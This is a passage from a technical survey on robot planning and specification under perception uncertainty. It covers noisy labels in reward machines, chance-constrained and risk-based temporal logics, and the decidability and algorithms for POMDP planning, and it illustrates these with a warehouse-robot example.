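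On three office tasks and three tasks with moving coloured balls, Prob-IRM usually did about as well as a handwritten machine, though it needed more training. An earlier learning method that assumed labels were correct did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it. The noisiest sensors had a "confidence" of 80%, meaning 80% of their detections were correct. In an office with coffee in two of 108 cells, a sensor must be right in about 99.5% of all readings to reach that level, so the test is less demanding than the 80% figure suggests. In most tests, only the sensor for the first stage of the task was noisy. Even so, performance at 80% confidence began to fall when the robot had to visit four places in order and collapsed at five, because few runs produced a record without errors.

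In a test where all the sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. The correct machine allowed the robot to finish in a single step if coffee and office were in the same place. Small probabilities of this added up over the run, so the software often treated the task as complete and stopped early. They added up more slowly in the learned machine. A specification that is correct for perfect labels may not be the best one for noisy labels.

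Prob-IRM uses independent updating. If the robot stays in a cell where the sensor reports coffee, the method's probability of coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 with a second report and 0.96 with a third. If all the reports share one cause, the probability should stay at 0.65. If the sensor's errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives 0.995 after the second report. 0.88 is wrong in both cases because the method treats the presence of coffee, as well as the sensor error, as a new event with each report.

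### When a learner seeks out the errors

An error rate measured on typical situations can badly underestimate the errors that affect a robot's decisions, because planning and learning select for favourable labels. Suppose the warehouse robot has 100 possible shortcuts, all of which pass too close to someone, and its perception software wrongly labels each one "clear" with probability 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A planner looking for the fastest clear route will then choose a mislabelled shortcut, so every shortcut it accepts is unsafe even though the labels are 99% accurate.

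A learner can find such errors by trial and error over thousands of runs. Li and colleagues observed this in three of their environments. In the traffic task, a robot with a forward-facing camera must fetch a package and return home without running a red light. In the kitchen task, the robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house, and each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done.

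| Task | Naive method | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Digs up pyrite and goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different places |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Goes in and does the chores |

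When the robot reverses through the junction, it can't see the light. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method records no violation. A more accurate image classifier wouldn't solve this, because the light isn't in the image. In the kitchen task, independent updating treats each step outside the kitchen as a new one-in-three chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, it gives each chore a 98% chance of being done, although the robot has seen nothing. The robot therefore has no reason to enter the kitchen.

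These robots received the true reward during training, so the one that ran red lights was penalized, but only when it returned home. By then the recorded state of the machine showed no violation, which probably made it hard for the learning algorithm to connect the penalty with the crossing.

The incentive is more direct in Prob-IRM, where the training reward depends on the software's estimate of the probability that the task is finished. In principle, a robot could earn reward by staying where a sensor wrongly reports success. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings inflate these probabilities but found little practical effect in their own tests. In the kitchen task, however, this inflation was enough to make a robot fail completely.

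The experiments suggest that different remedies work against different errors. Keeping a probability instead of a yes or no was enough to stop the robot from reversing through red lights. It didn't help in the kitchen, where the software also had to account for successive labels being about the same fact. In the mining task, the software did this with a simple rule, updating the probability only the first time the robot dug in a cell. That rule is hard to apply in continuous spaces, where the robot rarely returns to exactly the same position.

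A robot also benefits from being able to get a better reading. The simulated car had to touch a pillar of a named colour, and its labels were least certain near the distance where it started to count as touching the pillar. All three methods learned the task. Li and colleagues attribute this to the car driving closer to the pillar, where the label was no longer in doubt.

Temporal dependency modelling was the most reliable method, but it needs training runs that record the true state of the machine. Li and colleagues used 2,000 such runs for each of the three larger tasks, and warn that predictions may be poor for state changes that are rare in the data. For the warehouse robot, the rarest events would include collisions with people, which nobody can stage in large numbers for training.

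## Can a requirement be stated in terms of probability or belief?

A robot with a noisy sensor can't be certain that a person is at least 0.5 m away, but it can calculate how likely that is. The designer can therefore add "with probability at least 95%" to the requirement "the robot is at least 0.5 m from every person". The result is a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. It depends on the robot's belief and not directly on the true state.

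### How much distance 95% confidence requires

Suppose the robot's belief about the distance d to the nearest person is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation σ. If the robot has only one reading, m is that reading and σ is 0.1 meters. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x, and let δ be the permitted risk, here 0.05.

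1. Measuring distances from the mean in units of σ gives P(d ≥ 0.5) = Φ((m − 0.5)/σ).
2. The constraint P(d ≥ 0.5) ≥ 1 − δ therefore means Φ((m − 0.5)/σ) ≥ 1 − δ.
3. Φ always increases, so we can invert it: m ≥ 0.5 + σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645, so the estimated distance must be at least 0.5 + 0.1645, or about 0.66 m.

The result, G (m ≥ 0.66), is an ordinary STL formula about the estimate. It no longer contains a probability, so software written for ordinary STL can handle it. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2020) proves that a similar replacement works for whole STL formulas if the robot's motion and the basic conditions are linear.

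A robot that plans ahead needs a larger margin, because it doesn't yet know what its estimates will be. *Planning with SiMBA* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2022) therefore adds two variances, one for the error in the estimate and one for how far the estimate may stray from the plan. If each has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the combined standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14 m, and the planned distance must be at least 0.73 m.

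Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, derive a more general form for obstacles whose boundaries are uncertain. In their version, a position x is safe if α·x < 0. The weights α come from a classifier that learns from sensor data, and they are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The constraint P(α·x < 0) > 1 − δ becomes

μ·x + Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) √(xᵀΣx) < 0.

The square root is the standard deviation of α·x, so it has the same role as σ above. (The middle lines of the paper's derivation omit the root, but the last line is correct.) This margin depends on the robot's position because a small error in a wall's estimated angle matters more further along the wall.

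### From one step to 100

The 0.66 m limit controls the risk at a single step. If the estimate is 0.66 m at all 100 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of a run without a violation is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

The union bound gives a way to limit the risk of the whole run. It says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If Vᵢ is a violation at step i, then

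P(V₁ or V₂ or … or V₁₀₀) ≤ P(V₁) + P(V₂) + … + P(V₁₀₀).

To keep the total at or below 5%, we can allow each step a risk of 0.05/100 = 0.0005. Φ⁻¹(0.9995) is about 3.29, so the estimated distance must be at least 0.83 m at every step. Cutting the risk per step a hundredfold adds less than 17 cm because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly. A 5% risk per run still allows a violation in about one run out of 20.

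The union bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, but it can greatly overstate the risk, because a run with violations at 30 steps counts 30 times in the sum. When errors are independent, a run rarely has more than one violation, so the true risk at 0.83 m is 4.9%, close to the bound. But if a loose sensor mount gives every reading in a run the same error, a robot that keeps a constant estimated distance violates the rule either at every step or at none. The risk for the whole run at 0.83 m is then only 0.05%, and an estimated distance of 0.66 m would be enough to keep it at 5%.

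Splitting the risk equally is also wasteful, because a step spent 2 m from the nearest person uses almost none of its share. Risk allocation means choosing a separate δᵢ for each step, with a total of at most 5%. Suppose the robot must take two steps through a gap where its estimated distance from the nearest person can be at most 0.70 m. The equal split forbids this. But the risk at 0.70 m is 2.3% per step, or about 4.55% for both, which leaves 0.45% for the other 98 steps. The robot can go through the gap if it keeps an estimated distance of at least 0.89 m everywhere else.

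*Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and colleagues, 2018) includes a method for distributing risk in this way, and reports that it finds plans that score better on the planning objective without raising the overall risk. But risk allocation doesn't correct for errors that share a cause, because the union bound still requires the shares to add up to 5%.

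### Where the probability goes in the formula

A designer can put the probability around a whole requirement or inside it:

- P≥0.95 [G[0,100] (d ≥ 0.5)] requires a probability of at least 95% that the robot keeps its distance throughout the run.
- G[0,100] (P(d ≥ 0.5) ≥ 0.95) requires a probability of at least 95% at each step.

The first version is stricter for "always", as the 0.6% figure shows, and the second is stricter for "eventually". If the robot makes five attempts to hand over a parcel, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 97%. The robot then satisfies P≥0.95 [F[0,100] delivered], but not F[0,100] (P(delivered) ≥ 0.95), because the probability of delivery doesn't reach 95% at any single step.

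Yoo and Belta (2015), in *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, put the probability on the outside. Their main example is a drone with a noisy camera that searches for hidden targets. The probability operator can also appear within a larger formula. In one mission, the drone must find a suspect called Tom within 60 minutes and, whenever it is certain of Tom's location, find a second suspect, Jerry, within 30:

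F[0,60] Tom ∧ G[0,60] (P=1[Tom] ⇒ F[0,30] Jerry).

The probability of a whole timed formula depends on how events at different steps are related, which is difficult to model. Yoo and Belta avoid modeling these relationships by multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent. In one calculation, a condition must hold at least once in each of two four-step windows, and their rule gives 0.988 × 0.976 ≈ 0.964. But the windows share three steps, so even if the steps are independent, the correct answer is 0.969.

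The error can be much larger when the steps concern the same fact, as with independent updating in reward machines. If there is a 50% chance that a parcel is on a certain shelf and the robot stands there for ten steps, the rule gives a 99.9% chance that the robot is eventually at a shelf with a parcel.

Sadigh and Kapoor attach the probability to each basic condition inside the formula. Confusingly, both pairs call their logic probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL). Jha and colleagues also put probabilities inside the formula in chance-constrained temporal logic (C2TL), but there one probability can cover several conditions at once. They argue that the timing in a specification, such as the order of places to visit, comes from the mission and usually isn't uncertain, while perception gives information about one moment.

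Two other logics keep the same structure but replace the probability. Gaussian distribution temporal logic (GDTL), from *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Vasile, Leahy and colleagues, 2016), uses conditions on the mean and variance of the belief. Risk STL, from Safaoui and colleagues, uses a risk measure, a number that can reflect how bad a violation would be as well as how likely it is.

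| Logic | Formula for the warehouse robot | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PrSTL (Yoo and Belta) | P≥0.95 [G[0,100] (d ≥ 0.5)] | The robot keeps its distance throughout the run with probability at least 95% |
| PrSTL (Sadigh and Kapoor) | G[0,100] (P(d ≥ 0.5) > 0.95) | At each step, the robot is more than 95% sure of its distance |
| C2TL | G[0,100] (P(d₁ ≥ 0.5 ∧ d₂ ≥ 0.5) ≥ 0.95) | At each step, the robot is at least 95% sure that it is clear of both of two people |
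| GDTL | G (m ≥ 0.66 ∧ σ² ≤ 0.01) | The estimated distance never drops below 0.66 m, and its variance never exceeds 0.01 m² |
| Risk STL | G[0,100] (CVaR₀.₀₅(0.5 − d) ≤ 0) | At each step, the distance averaged over the worst 5% of cases is at least 0.5 m |

Only the first formula directly limits the risk of the whole run. In risk STL, for example, the risk of violating an "always" formula is the largest risk at any one step, so 100 equally risky steps count no more than one. Jha and colleagues' argument doesn't remove this problem, because even if each reading concerns a single moment, a person hit at any of the 100 moments is hurt.

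The case for per-step constraints is mostly practical. Ho and colleagues describe them as a relaxation of the harder problem of maximising the probability of success, and say this relaxation makes fast planning possible. A designer can still guarantee an "always" requirement over the whole run by raising the per-step threshold from 0.95 to 0.9995 and applying the union bound. The resulting margin may be larger than necessary, whereas Yoo and Belta's multiplication may give the wrong probability.

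### How bad a violation would be

A chance constraint does not account for the severity of a violation, and neither does the level of violation in minimum-violation planning. Some risk measures from finance do account for severity. Let X = 0.5 − d be the number of metres by which the robot is too close, so X is negative when the robot is farther away than required.

- The value-at-risk, VaR_δ(X), is the smallest number t for which P(X ≤ t) ≥ 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, X is no greater than this number in at least 95% of cases.
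- The conditional value-at-risk, CVaR_δ(X), is the average of X over the worst δ of cases. Formally, it is the lowest value of t + E[max(X − t, 0)]/δ over all t, where E is the expected value.

Requiring VaR₀.₀₅(X) ≤ 0 is the same as requiring P(d ≥ 0.5) ≥ 0.95, so a chance constraint is a limit on value-at-risk. Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between two routes:

| Route | Usual distance | Distance otherwise | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
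|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the loading bay | 0.60 m (96%) | 0.05 m (4%) | −0.10 m | 0.34 m |
| Past the office | 0.60 m (94%) | 0.49 m (6%) | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |

The chance constraint accepts the loading bay, where the robot nearly touches someone on one trip in 25, and rejects the office, where the robot comes 1 cm too close slightly too often. CVaR ranks the routes the other way round. For the loading bay, the worst 5% of trips are the 4% with X = 0.45 and another 1% with X = −0.10, so the average X over them is 0.34 m.

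Value-at-risk can also be misleading when risks are combined. Suppose each of two cartons has an independent 4% chance of breaking. The value-at-risk at 5% is zero broken cartons for either carton alone, but one for both together, because the chance of at least one breakage is 7.8%. Safaoui and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and argue for "coherent" risk measures, for which the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the individual risks. CVaR is coherent. In this example, it is 0.8 cartons for each alone and about 1.03 for both, which is less than the sum of 1.6.

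If the belief is a bell curve, the choice between VaR and CVaR hardly matters. A 5% limit on CVaR then requires an estimated distance of 0.71 m, the same distance that a chance constraint requires when it is raised from 95% to 98%. CVaR is more useful when the belief has a small second peak, for example because the person may have stepped out from behind a shelf.

### Requirements on uncertainty itself

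Some requirements concern how precise the robot's estimates are. A robot 5 m from the nearest person satisfies the chance constraint even if its distance estimate has a standard error of 2.7 m, but a designer may not want it to drive fast with such a poor estimate.

An early logic for such requirements was distribution temporal logic, from Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Distribution Temporal Logic*. Its formulas can refer both to the robot's belief and to the hidden true state. GDTL refers only to the belief. Vasile and colleagues tested it on a wheeled robot that shuttled between two regions of a room of about 4.1 m by 3.5 m, while four fixed cameras tracked its position. If v is the total variance of the estimate, two of the requirements were

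G (v ≤ 0.9) ∧ G (corridor ⇒ v ≤ 0.6).

The robot therefore needed a better estimate in the two corridors than elsewhere. It met the full specification in all 24 rounds over nine trials.

These limits are loose, since v = 0.6 would mean a typical error of 0.77 m if all the variance were in the position. The sum also includes the variance of the robot's heading, so it adds square metres to squared angles. The rule against entering the obstacle applies to the estimated position, so a robot could satisfy it while touching the obstacle. *Control in belief space with temporal logic specifications using vision-based localization* (Leahy, Cristofalo and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, also limits position uncertainty, but uses a flying robot instead of fixed cameras to locate the ground vehicle.

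Limits on uncertainty can make a robot look for information without an explicit instruction to explore. Han, Verhagen and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming*, simulate a robot that gets more accurate position readings in bright places than in dark ones. Its specification is

G[0,34] (certain ∨ slow) ∧ F[0,35] goal ∧ (start U[0,35] certain).

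The robot must move slowly whenever it is uncertain, stay in its starting region until it is certain, and reach the goal by step 35. "Certain" means that the total variance is at most 0.05, and "slow" means that the speed is at most 0.35. In the best plan, the robot first moves slowly towards the brighter part of the starting region instead of towards the goal. At step 13 the variance drops below the limit, and the robot speeds up.

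A chance constraint can also make a robot reduce its uncertainty before it acts. In a second test, the gap between two obstacles is too narrow for the robot's initial uncertainty, so the robot detours to a light before going through. For the warehouse robot, averaging four independent readings halves the standard error to 0.05 m and cuts the required distance from 0.66 m to 0.58 m.

Han and colleagues plan as if each future reading will exactly match its prediction. In the plan, the estimate therefore stays on the planned path, and the second variance that Ho and colleagues add is left out. A robot following such a plan would have to recheck its constraints as real readings arrived.

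A designer who limits variance still needs a distance constraint, because a robot that is almost certain a person is 0.3 m away satisfies the variance limit.

### Lack of confidence is not confidence in the opposite

In ordinary logic, either a statement or its negation is true, but a robot may be unable to establish either one with the required confidence. If the estimated distance is 0.55 m, the probability that the robot is far enough from the person is 69%, so it can't establish with 95% confidence that it is far enough away or that it is too close. It can't establish either for any estimate between about 0.34 m and 0.66 m.

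This makes it easy to write a dangerous formula. Suppose a designer defines *near* as "a person is within 0.5 m with probability above 95%" and then writes G ¬near. This formula allows a robot to be 90% sure that it is too close, even though it looks like the original integrity constraint. Ho and colleagues point out this problem and add a separate proposition for being outside a region with high probability. The designer would then write G clear, where *clear* means that there is at least a 95% probability that nobody is within 0.5 m.

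Jha and colleagues use two kinds of negation. The logical negation of P(A) ≥ 1 − δ is P(A) < 1 − δ, and its probabilistic negation is P(not A) ≥ 1 − δ. They prove that for δ below 0.5, the probabilistic negation implies the logical one, so the robot can't be confident of both A and not-A. A larger δ allows both. If δ is 0.8, for example, each statement needs a probability of only 20%, so a 50:50 belief satisfies both. Sadigh and Kapoor's logic has only the probabilistic negation, so a formula and its negation can both be true or both be false.

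A robot may be less than 95% confident both that a person is too close and that the way is clear. This gap is useful if the designer decides what the robot should do in it. For example, at an estimated distance of 0.40 m, the probability that a person is too close is 84%. The rule "stop if a person is too close with 95% confidence" lets the robot keep driving at that distance, while "stop unless the way is clear with 95% confidence" makes it stop but also causes more unnecessary stops.

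### When the belief is wrong

A belief can satisfy the formula while the world violates it, because every probability in the formula comes from a model of the sensor. If the standard error is really 0.2 m instead of the modeled 0.1 m, the risk per step at an estimated distance of 0.83 m is 5% instead of 0.05%. This is a hundred times what the designer allowed, but the robot still calculates that it meets the requirement.

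In Sadigh and Kapoor's test, a simulated quadrotor has to fly under a ceiling whose position it learns from its sensors. The formula requires it to stay in the safe region with more than 95% probability at all times. Its initial belief put the ceiling too high, and the quadrotor would have crashed if it had relied on that belief throughout. Sadigh and Kapoor address this by having the software update the belief at every step.

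More data corrects an early guess like this one, but not a consistent sensor error. Suppose every distance reading is 5 cm too long, and the robot averages 100 readings of a person who is standing still. The calculated standard error falls to 1 cm, so the robot accepts an estimated distance of 0.52 m, but the person is about 0.47 m away. The extra readings reduced the robot's calculated uncertainty and let it move closer, and a limit on variance wouldn't prevent this.

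Another possible mistake is to assume a bell curve when large errors are more common than it predicts. Safaoui and colleagues offer a constraint that holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. It replaces the factor Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) with √((1 − δ)/δ). For δ = 0.05, the factor rises from 1.645 to 4.36, and the required distance rises from 0.66 m to 0.94 m. If the 5% risk is split over 100 steps, the factor is 44.7 and the robot would have to stay about 5 m from everyone, making it useless in most warehouses.

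The method was tested in simulation on two vehicles that had to avoid an obstacle while one of them reached a goal. The disturbances came from a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve. When the controller did not account for them, 84 of 100 runs failed to reach the goal and some hit the obstacle. With the larger margins, 98 of 100 runs reached the goal. But the disturbances affected the vehicles' motion, not their sensors. The margins also stopped growing after one second of prediction, although the uncertainty kept growing.

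This method still needs the correct mean and variance, so it wouldn't help with the reading that is always 5 cm too long. Finding such an error requires comparing the robot's beliefs with measured distances and counting how often its claims are right. A few hundred independent comparisons are enough for a rough check of a 95% claim. A 99.95% claim, which the 100-step version needs, should fail only once in 2,000 comparisons, so checking it takes many thousands. Methods that derive error bounds directly from such comparisons don't assume a bell curve, but they also need a lot of data to support a 99.95% claim.

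## Can a plan be found when the robot sees only part of the world?

Limits on risk or belief define what an acceptable plan is, but software still has to find one. The standard method starts by turning the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the label sets of a run one at a time and records how far the task has got. For F delivered ∧ G ¬near, three states are enough:

- *Open*: nobody has been near, and there has been no delivery.
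- *Done*: nobody has been near, and there has been a delivery.
- *Failed*: somebody has been near. The automaton never leaves this state.

A finite run satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in *done*. On the run {request}, {}, {near}, {}, {delivered}, the automaton enters *failed* at the third set and stays there.

The planner then combines the automaton with the model of the robot to form a product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a robot state and an automaton state. Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023) use a version of it for tasks such as warehouse inspection in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*. In their version, action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability T(s′ | s, a), where q′ is the automaton state that follows q when the automaton reads L(s). A requirement about the order of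 events thus becomes a requirement to end in certain pairs. If the robot can see its state, efficient algorithms find the policy most likely to meet this requirement. The product can be large, because in the worst case the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Runs that never end need a different test for success. One such test gives each state a number and accepts a run if the lowest number that occurs infinitely often is even. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) applies this test to a space shuttle that supplies two stations. Travelling has the number 3, a delivery 2 and a bump into a station 1. A run therefore succeeds if the shuttle keeps making deliveries forever but bumps into a station only finitely many times.

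### What partial observation changes

A robot that can't observe its state also can't observe the state of the automaton. If there is a 5% chance that a person is within 0.5 m, there is at least a 5% chance that the automaton is in *failed*. So the belief has to cover pairs (s, q), and the planner has to choose one action that suits all the pairs the robot might be in.

Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, show how a plan made for full observation can mislead. In their example, two states look identical. The robot must take action c in one of them, but c leads to a trap in the other. A robot that could tell the states apart would succeed with probability 1 from either, but no plan achieves this for a robot that can't. A planner that scores each state by what a robot with perfect sensing could achieve misses this difference, so it gives two opening actions the same score,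 though only one is good.

Planners can avoid a hidden automaton state by defining the propositions on the robot's belief. In the method of Ho and colleagues, a proposition is true if the belief assigns a high enough probability to the robot being in a region. The software can compute this probability, so it can always determine the automaton's state. However, the plan then satisfies a formula about the robot's beliefs and not directly about the world.

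### What no algorithm can decide

Some planning problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. Suppose the warehouse robot must keep making deliveries through a dark aisle forever, but may come too close to a person only finitely many times. After each delivery, a person enters the aisle and then leaves with probability 1/2 at each time step. The robot can't see whether the person has left, but it can wait.

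If the robot waits n steps before the n-th delivery, its risk on that delivery is 1/2ⁿ. The expected total number of violations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the actual number is finite with probability 1. If the robot never waits more than 10 steps, its risk is at least 1/1,024 every time, and over infinitely many deliveries it violates the rule infinitely often. The task is possible, but only for a controller that can count without limit.

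Deciding such questions in general requires determining whether any infinite schedule keeps the total risk finite, which no algorithm can do for every POMDP. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) notes that the problem is undecidable even when the only requirement is that a bad state occur finitely often.

Replacing the belief with the set of possible states doesn't solve the problem. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states and no useful readings. The robot must eventually stop visiting the second state, which is impossible, but a planner that tracks only the set of possible states can conclude that the robot succeeds. With other requirements, such a planner can reject a task that is possible.

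The problem becomes decidable if the controller has finite memory. Such a controller and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, and whether a finite chain satisfies a formula with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. If any finite-memory controller works for a model with n states, one with at most 2⁶ⁿ memory states works too, so there is no need to try larger ones. For 11 states, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁹ memory states.

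| Question about a POMDP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the robot reach a goal with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it get as close to probability 1 as we like? | Undecidable |
| Can it satisfy any given LTL formula with probability 1? | Undecidable |
| Can it do so with finite memory? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can it satisfy the formula with probability at least 95%, using finite memory? | Undecidable |

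These results concern runs of unlimited length. Over the warehouse robot's 100 steps, every such question is decidable, but 4 actions and 10 possible readings per step give about 10¹⁶⁰ possible histories.

Better sensing can also make the problem decidable without a memory limit. If there is some chance at every step that the robot learns the exact state, deciding whether it can satisfy a formula with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, because uncertainty can't build up forever. A floor marker that the robot sometimes manages to scan would reveal the robot's position, but not the positions of people, which are also part of the state.

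*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) considers the case where the transition probabilities are also uncertain. Avoiding bad states with probability 1 is still EXPTIME-complete, but the general problem is undecidable.

### What exact tools have solved

Chatterjee and colleagues built a tool to search for a finite-memory controller that succeeds with probability 1. The tool stores information only about the states the robot might currently be in, so its running time depends mainly on how many states the robot cannot tell apart.

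| Task | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle supplies two stations, longest route | 15 | 1.0 s |
| Rover refuels by sampling rocks of unknown type | 3,921 | 15.0 s |
| Robot with short-range sensors patrols an office | 276 | 20.0 s |
| Robot with almost no position feedback patrols a maze | 258 | 668 s |

Finding a plan for the maze took over 40 times as long as for the rover problem, although the maze has far fewer states. In the maze, the robot learns where it is only in a few marked areas.

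An answer about whether a plan can succeed with probability 1 remains correct if the designer's probabilities are slightly wrong, as long as the model assigns probability zero to the right transitions. But many useful tasks have no such plan, because even a one-in-a-million risk of failure rules a controller out.

### Approximate planners

Most planners therefore look for a good probability of success instead of a perfect one. Ahmadi, Sharan and Burdick (2020), in *Stochastic Finite State Control of POMDPs with LTL Specifications*, start with a controller that has a small number of memory states. At each step, the controller picks an action and its next memory state at random, with probabilities that depend on its current memory state and the latest reading. The software makes success more likely by adjusting these probabilities and adding memory states. A user can stop the search at any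 time and keep the best controller found so far. But the search may settle on a controller that no small change improves, even if a very different one would be better. No algorithm can determine in general how much memory the best controller needs.

Point-based methods instead calculate the value of acting at a sample of beliefs the robot is likely to reach, and use these values to estimate the value at other beliefs. Kalagarla and colleagues use SARSOP, a point-based solver, to maximise a reward, such as fuel efficiency, while keeping the probability of satisfying a formula above a threshold. Their method adds a bonus for satisfying the formula and solves the problem repeatedly, raising the bonus if the last plan satisfied the formula too rarely and lowering it otherwise. The result is a random mixture of the plans from these rounds. Part of its error shrinks with the square root of the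 number of rounds, so halving that part takes four times as many rounds.

The robot picks one plan from the mixture before each run. If it chooses equally often between a plan that satisfies the formula 99% of the time and one that satisfies it 91% of the time, it meets a 95% threshold on average, but half of its runs use the 91% plan.

Zhou and colleagues use a reward that never overstates the chance of success. Their software looks for sets of states from which one shared plan succeeds with probability 1. If the robot's belief gives such a set a probability of 0.9, following that set's plan succeeds with probability at least 0.9. A planner that simulates possible futures then steers the robot towards beliefs with a high guaranteed chance of success. Once the robot reaches such a belief, it can use the verified plan or keep searching for a better one.

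This doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because the value is only a lower bound. The method translates each formula into a requirement to visit certain states infinitely often, and it is decidable whether a plan can meet such a requirement with probability 1. If the formula requires a condition to become permanent, the automaton has to guess when this has happened, and a robot's sensors may be too poor to ever confirm it.

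### Searching the space of beliefs

Real robots move through continuous space, where listing every state is impractical. Ho and colleagues search directly among beliefs, each described by an estimated position and its uncertainty. Their software first finds a short path through the automaton, such as "reach A, then surface". It then plans a rough route for a simplified robot that can move in any direction at full speed but has the same sensor model as the real one. Finally, it grows a tree of possible motions for the real robot, mostly near this route.

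The test used a simulated underwater robot that gets accurate position readings only near the surface. For the simplest task, reaching one region, the planner succeeded in all 100 trials with or without the rough route. For the most complex task, it found a plan within two minutes in 54% of trials with the rough route but in only 4% without it. A method that first divided the map into cells failed every time because it didn't account for how readings change the belief.

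If a plan exists, the probability that this search finds it approaches 1 as the search continues. But a failed search doesn't prove that there is no plan.

*Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019) splits the search between two programs. A model checker proposes a sequence of belief regions that satisfies the formula, such as "95% sure of being above the power line, then 95% sure of being at the pole". A second program looks for motions that produce this sequence. If it finds none, the sequence becomes a counterexample, which the model checker must avoid in its next proposal.

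In one simulation, a drone inspects two poles and returns to its charger. Its camera gives it a precise position only when it is directly above the power line, and elsewhere it relies on less accurate GPS. The drone first flies high above the line, where a position error is harmless, and descends once the camera has reduced its uncertainty about where it is. Planning movements to get better sensor readings is called active perception.

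The printed formula for this task is weaker than the task. It includes F ((pole1 ∨ line) U pole2), which a drone can satisfy by flying along the line to the second pole without visiting the first. F pole1 ∧ F pole2 would require the drone to visit both poles.

### Making the problem convex

Han and colleagues' October 2026 planning method for risk STL finds the best plan instead of just an acceptable one. It maximises the robustness value minus a small penalty for control effort. Earlier software did this with gradient-based optimisation, which improves a plan through small changes and can get stuck in a poor one.

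A problem is convex if every point on a straight line between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped. Small improvements then always lead to the best solution. Beliefs are usually described by their mean and variance (or covariance matrix, in several dimensions), which makes the problem non-convex. Han and colleagues replace the variance with its inverse, the precision.

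For the warehouse robot, 95% confidence requires an estimated distance of at least 0.5 + 1.645σ. The first two rows below describe beliefs that just meet this limit. The others are halfway between them, measured in variance or in precision:

| Belief | Variance | Precision | Estimated distance | Required distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 m | 0.04 | 25 | 0.829 m | 0.829 m |
| σ = 0.1 m | 0.01 | 100 | 0.665 m | 0.665 m |
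| Halfway in variance | 0.025 | 40 | 0.747 m | 0.760 m |
| Halfway in precision | 0.016 | 62.5 | 0.747 m | 0.708 m |

The halfway point in variance breaks the rule, while the one in precision satisfies it. This works for any required confidence above 50%.

Readings also have a simple effect on precision. A reading with a standard error of 0.1 m adds 1/0.1² = 100 to the precision, whatever it was before. However, the equation for how precision changes over time is still not convex, because movement reduces precision nonlinearly. Han and colleagues therefore require the new precision to be at most the amount given by the equation, instead of equal to it. This constraint is convex if the information from a reading is a concave function of position.

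The planner may now assume that the robot knows less than it will, but this never helps. Each risk or uncertainty condition becomes easier to meet as precision rises, and the formulas can't require the robot to be uncertain. If we replay any plan from the relaxed problem with the exact equation, precision at every step is at least as high, and so is the robustness value. Every plan for the original problem is also allowed in the relaxed one. The two problems therefore have the same best plans, and if the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original.

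Choices such as "reach goal 1 or goal 2" still aren't convex. The software represents them with variables that are either 0 or 1, which makes the whole problem a mixed-integer convex program. It uses similar variables if there are several well-lit areas. The proofs also assume linear motion, errors that follow a bell curve, and regions with straight edges.

### Two simulations and a detour to the light

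In the first simulation, the robot has 15 steps to pass between two obstacles and reach either of two goals. The second simulation is the cautious-motion task from the discussion of uncertainty limits. The robot has 35 steps and must move slowly until the uncertainty in its position is low enough. The baseline is a gradient-based solver that starts from eight initial plans and keeps the best result.

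| | Obstacles: Han and colleagues | Obstacles: baseline | Cautious motion: Han and colleagues | Cautious motion: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valid plan | 2.1 s | Not reported | 1.9 s | None found |
| Total time | 83.0 s | 170.1 s | 5.6 s | 204.1 s |
| Robustness value | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.0047 | −0.057 |

The new method was faster and found better plans in both tests. In the second, the baseline's best plan violated the specification, although the baseline might have succeeded from a different starting plan. The new method's margin in that test is tiny, and it combines speed, variance and position, which have different units. Neither test shows how the method performs with 100 steps, and each extra step adds yes-or-no choices.

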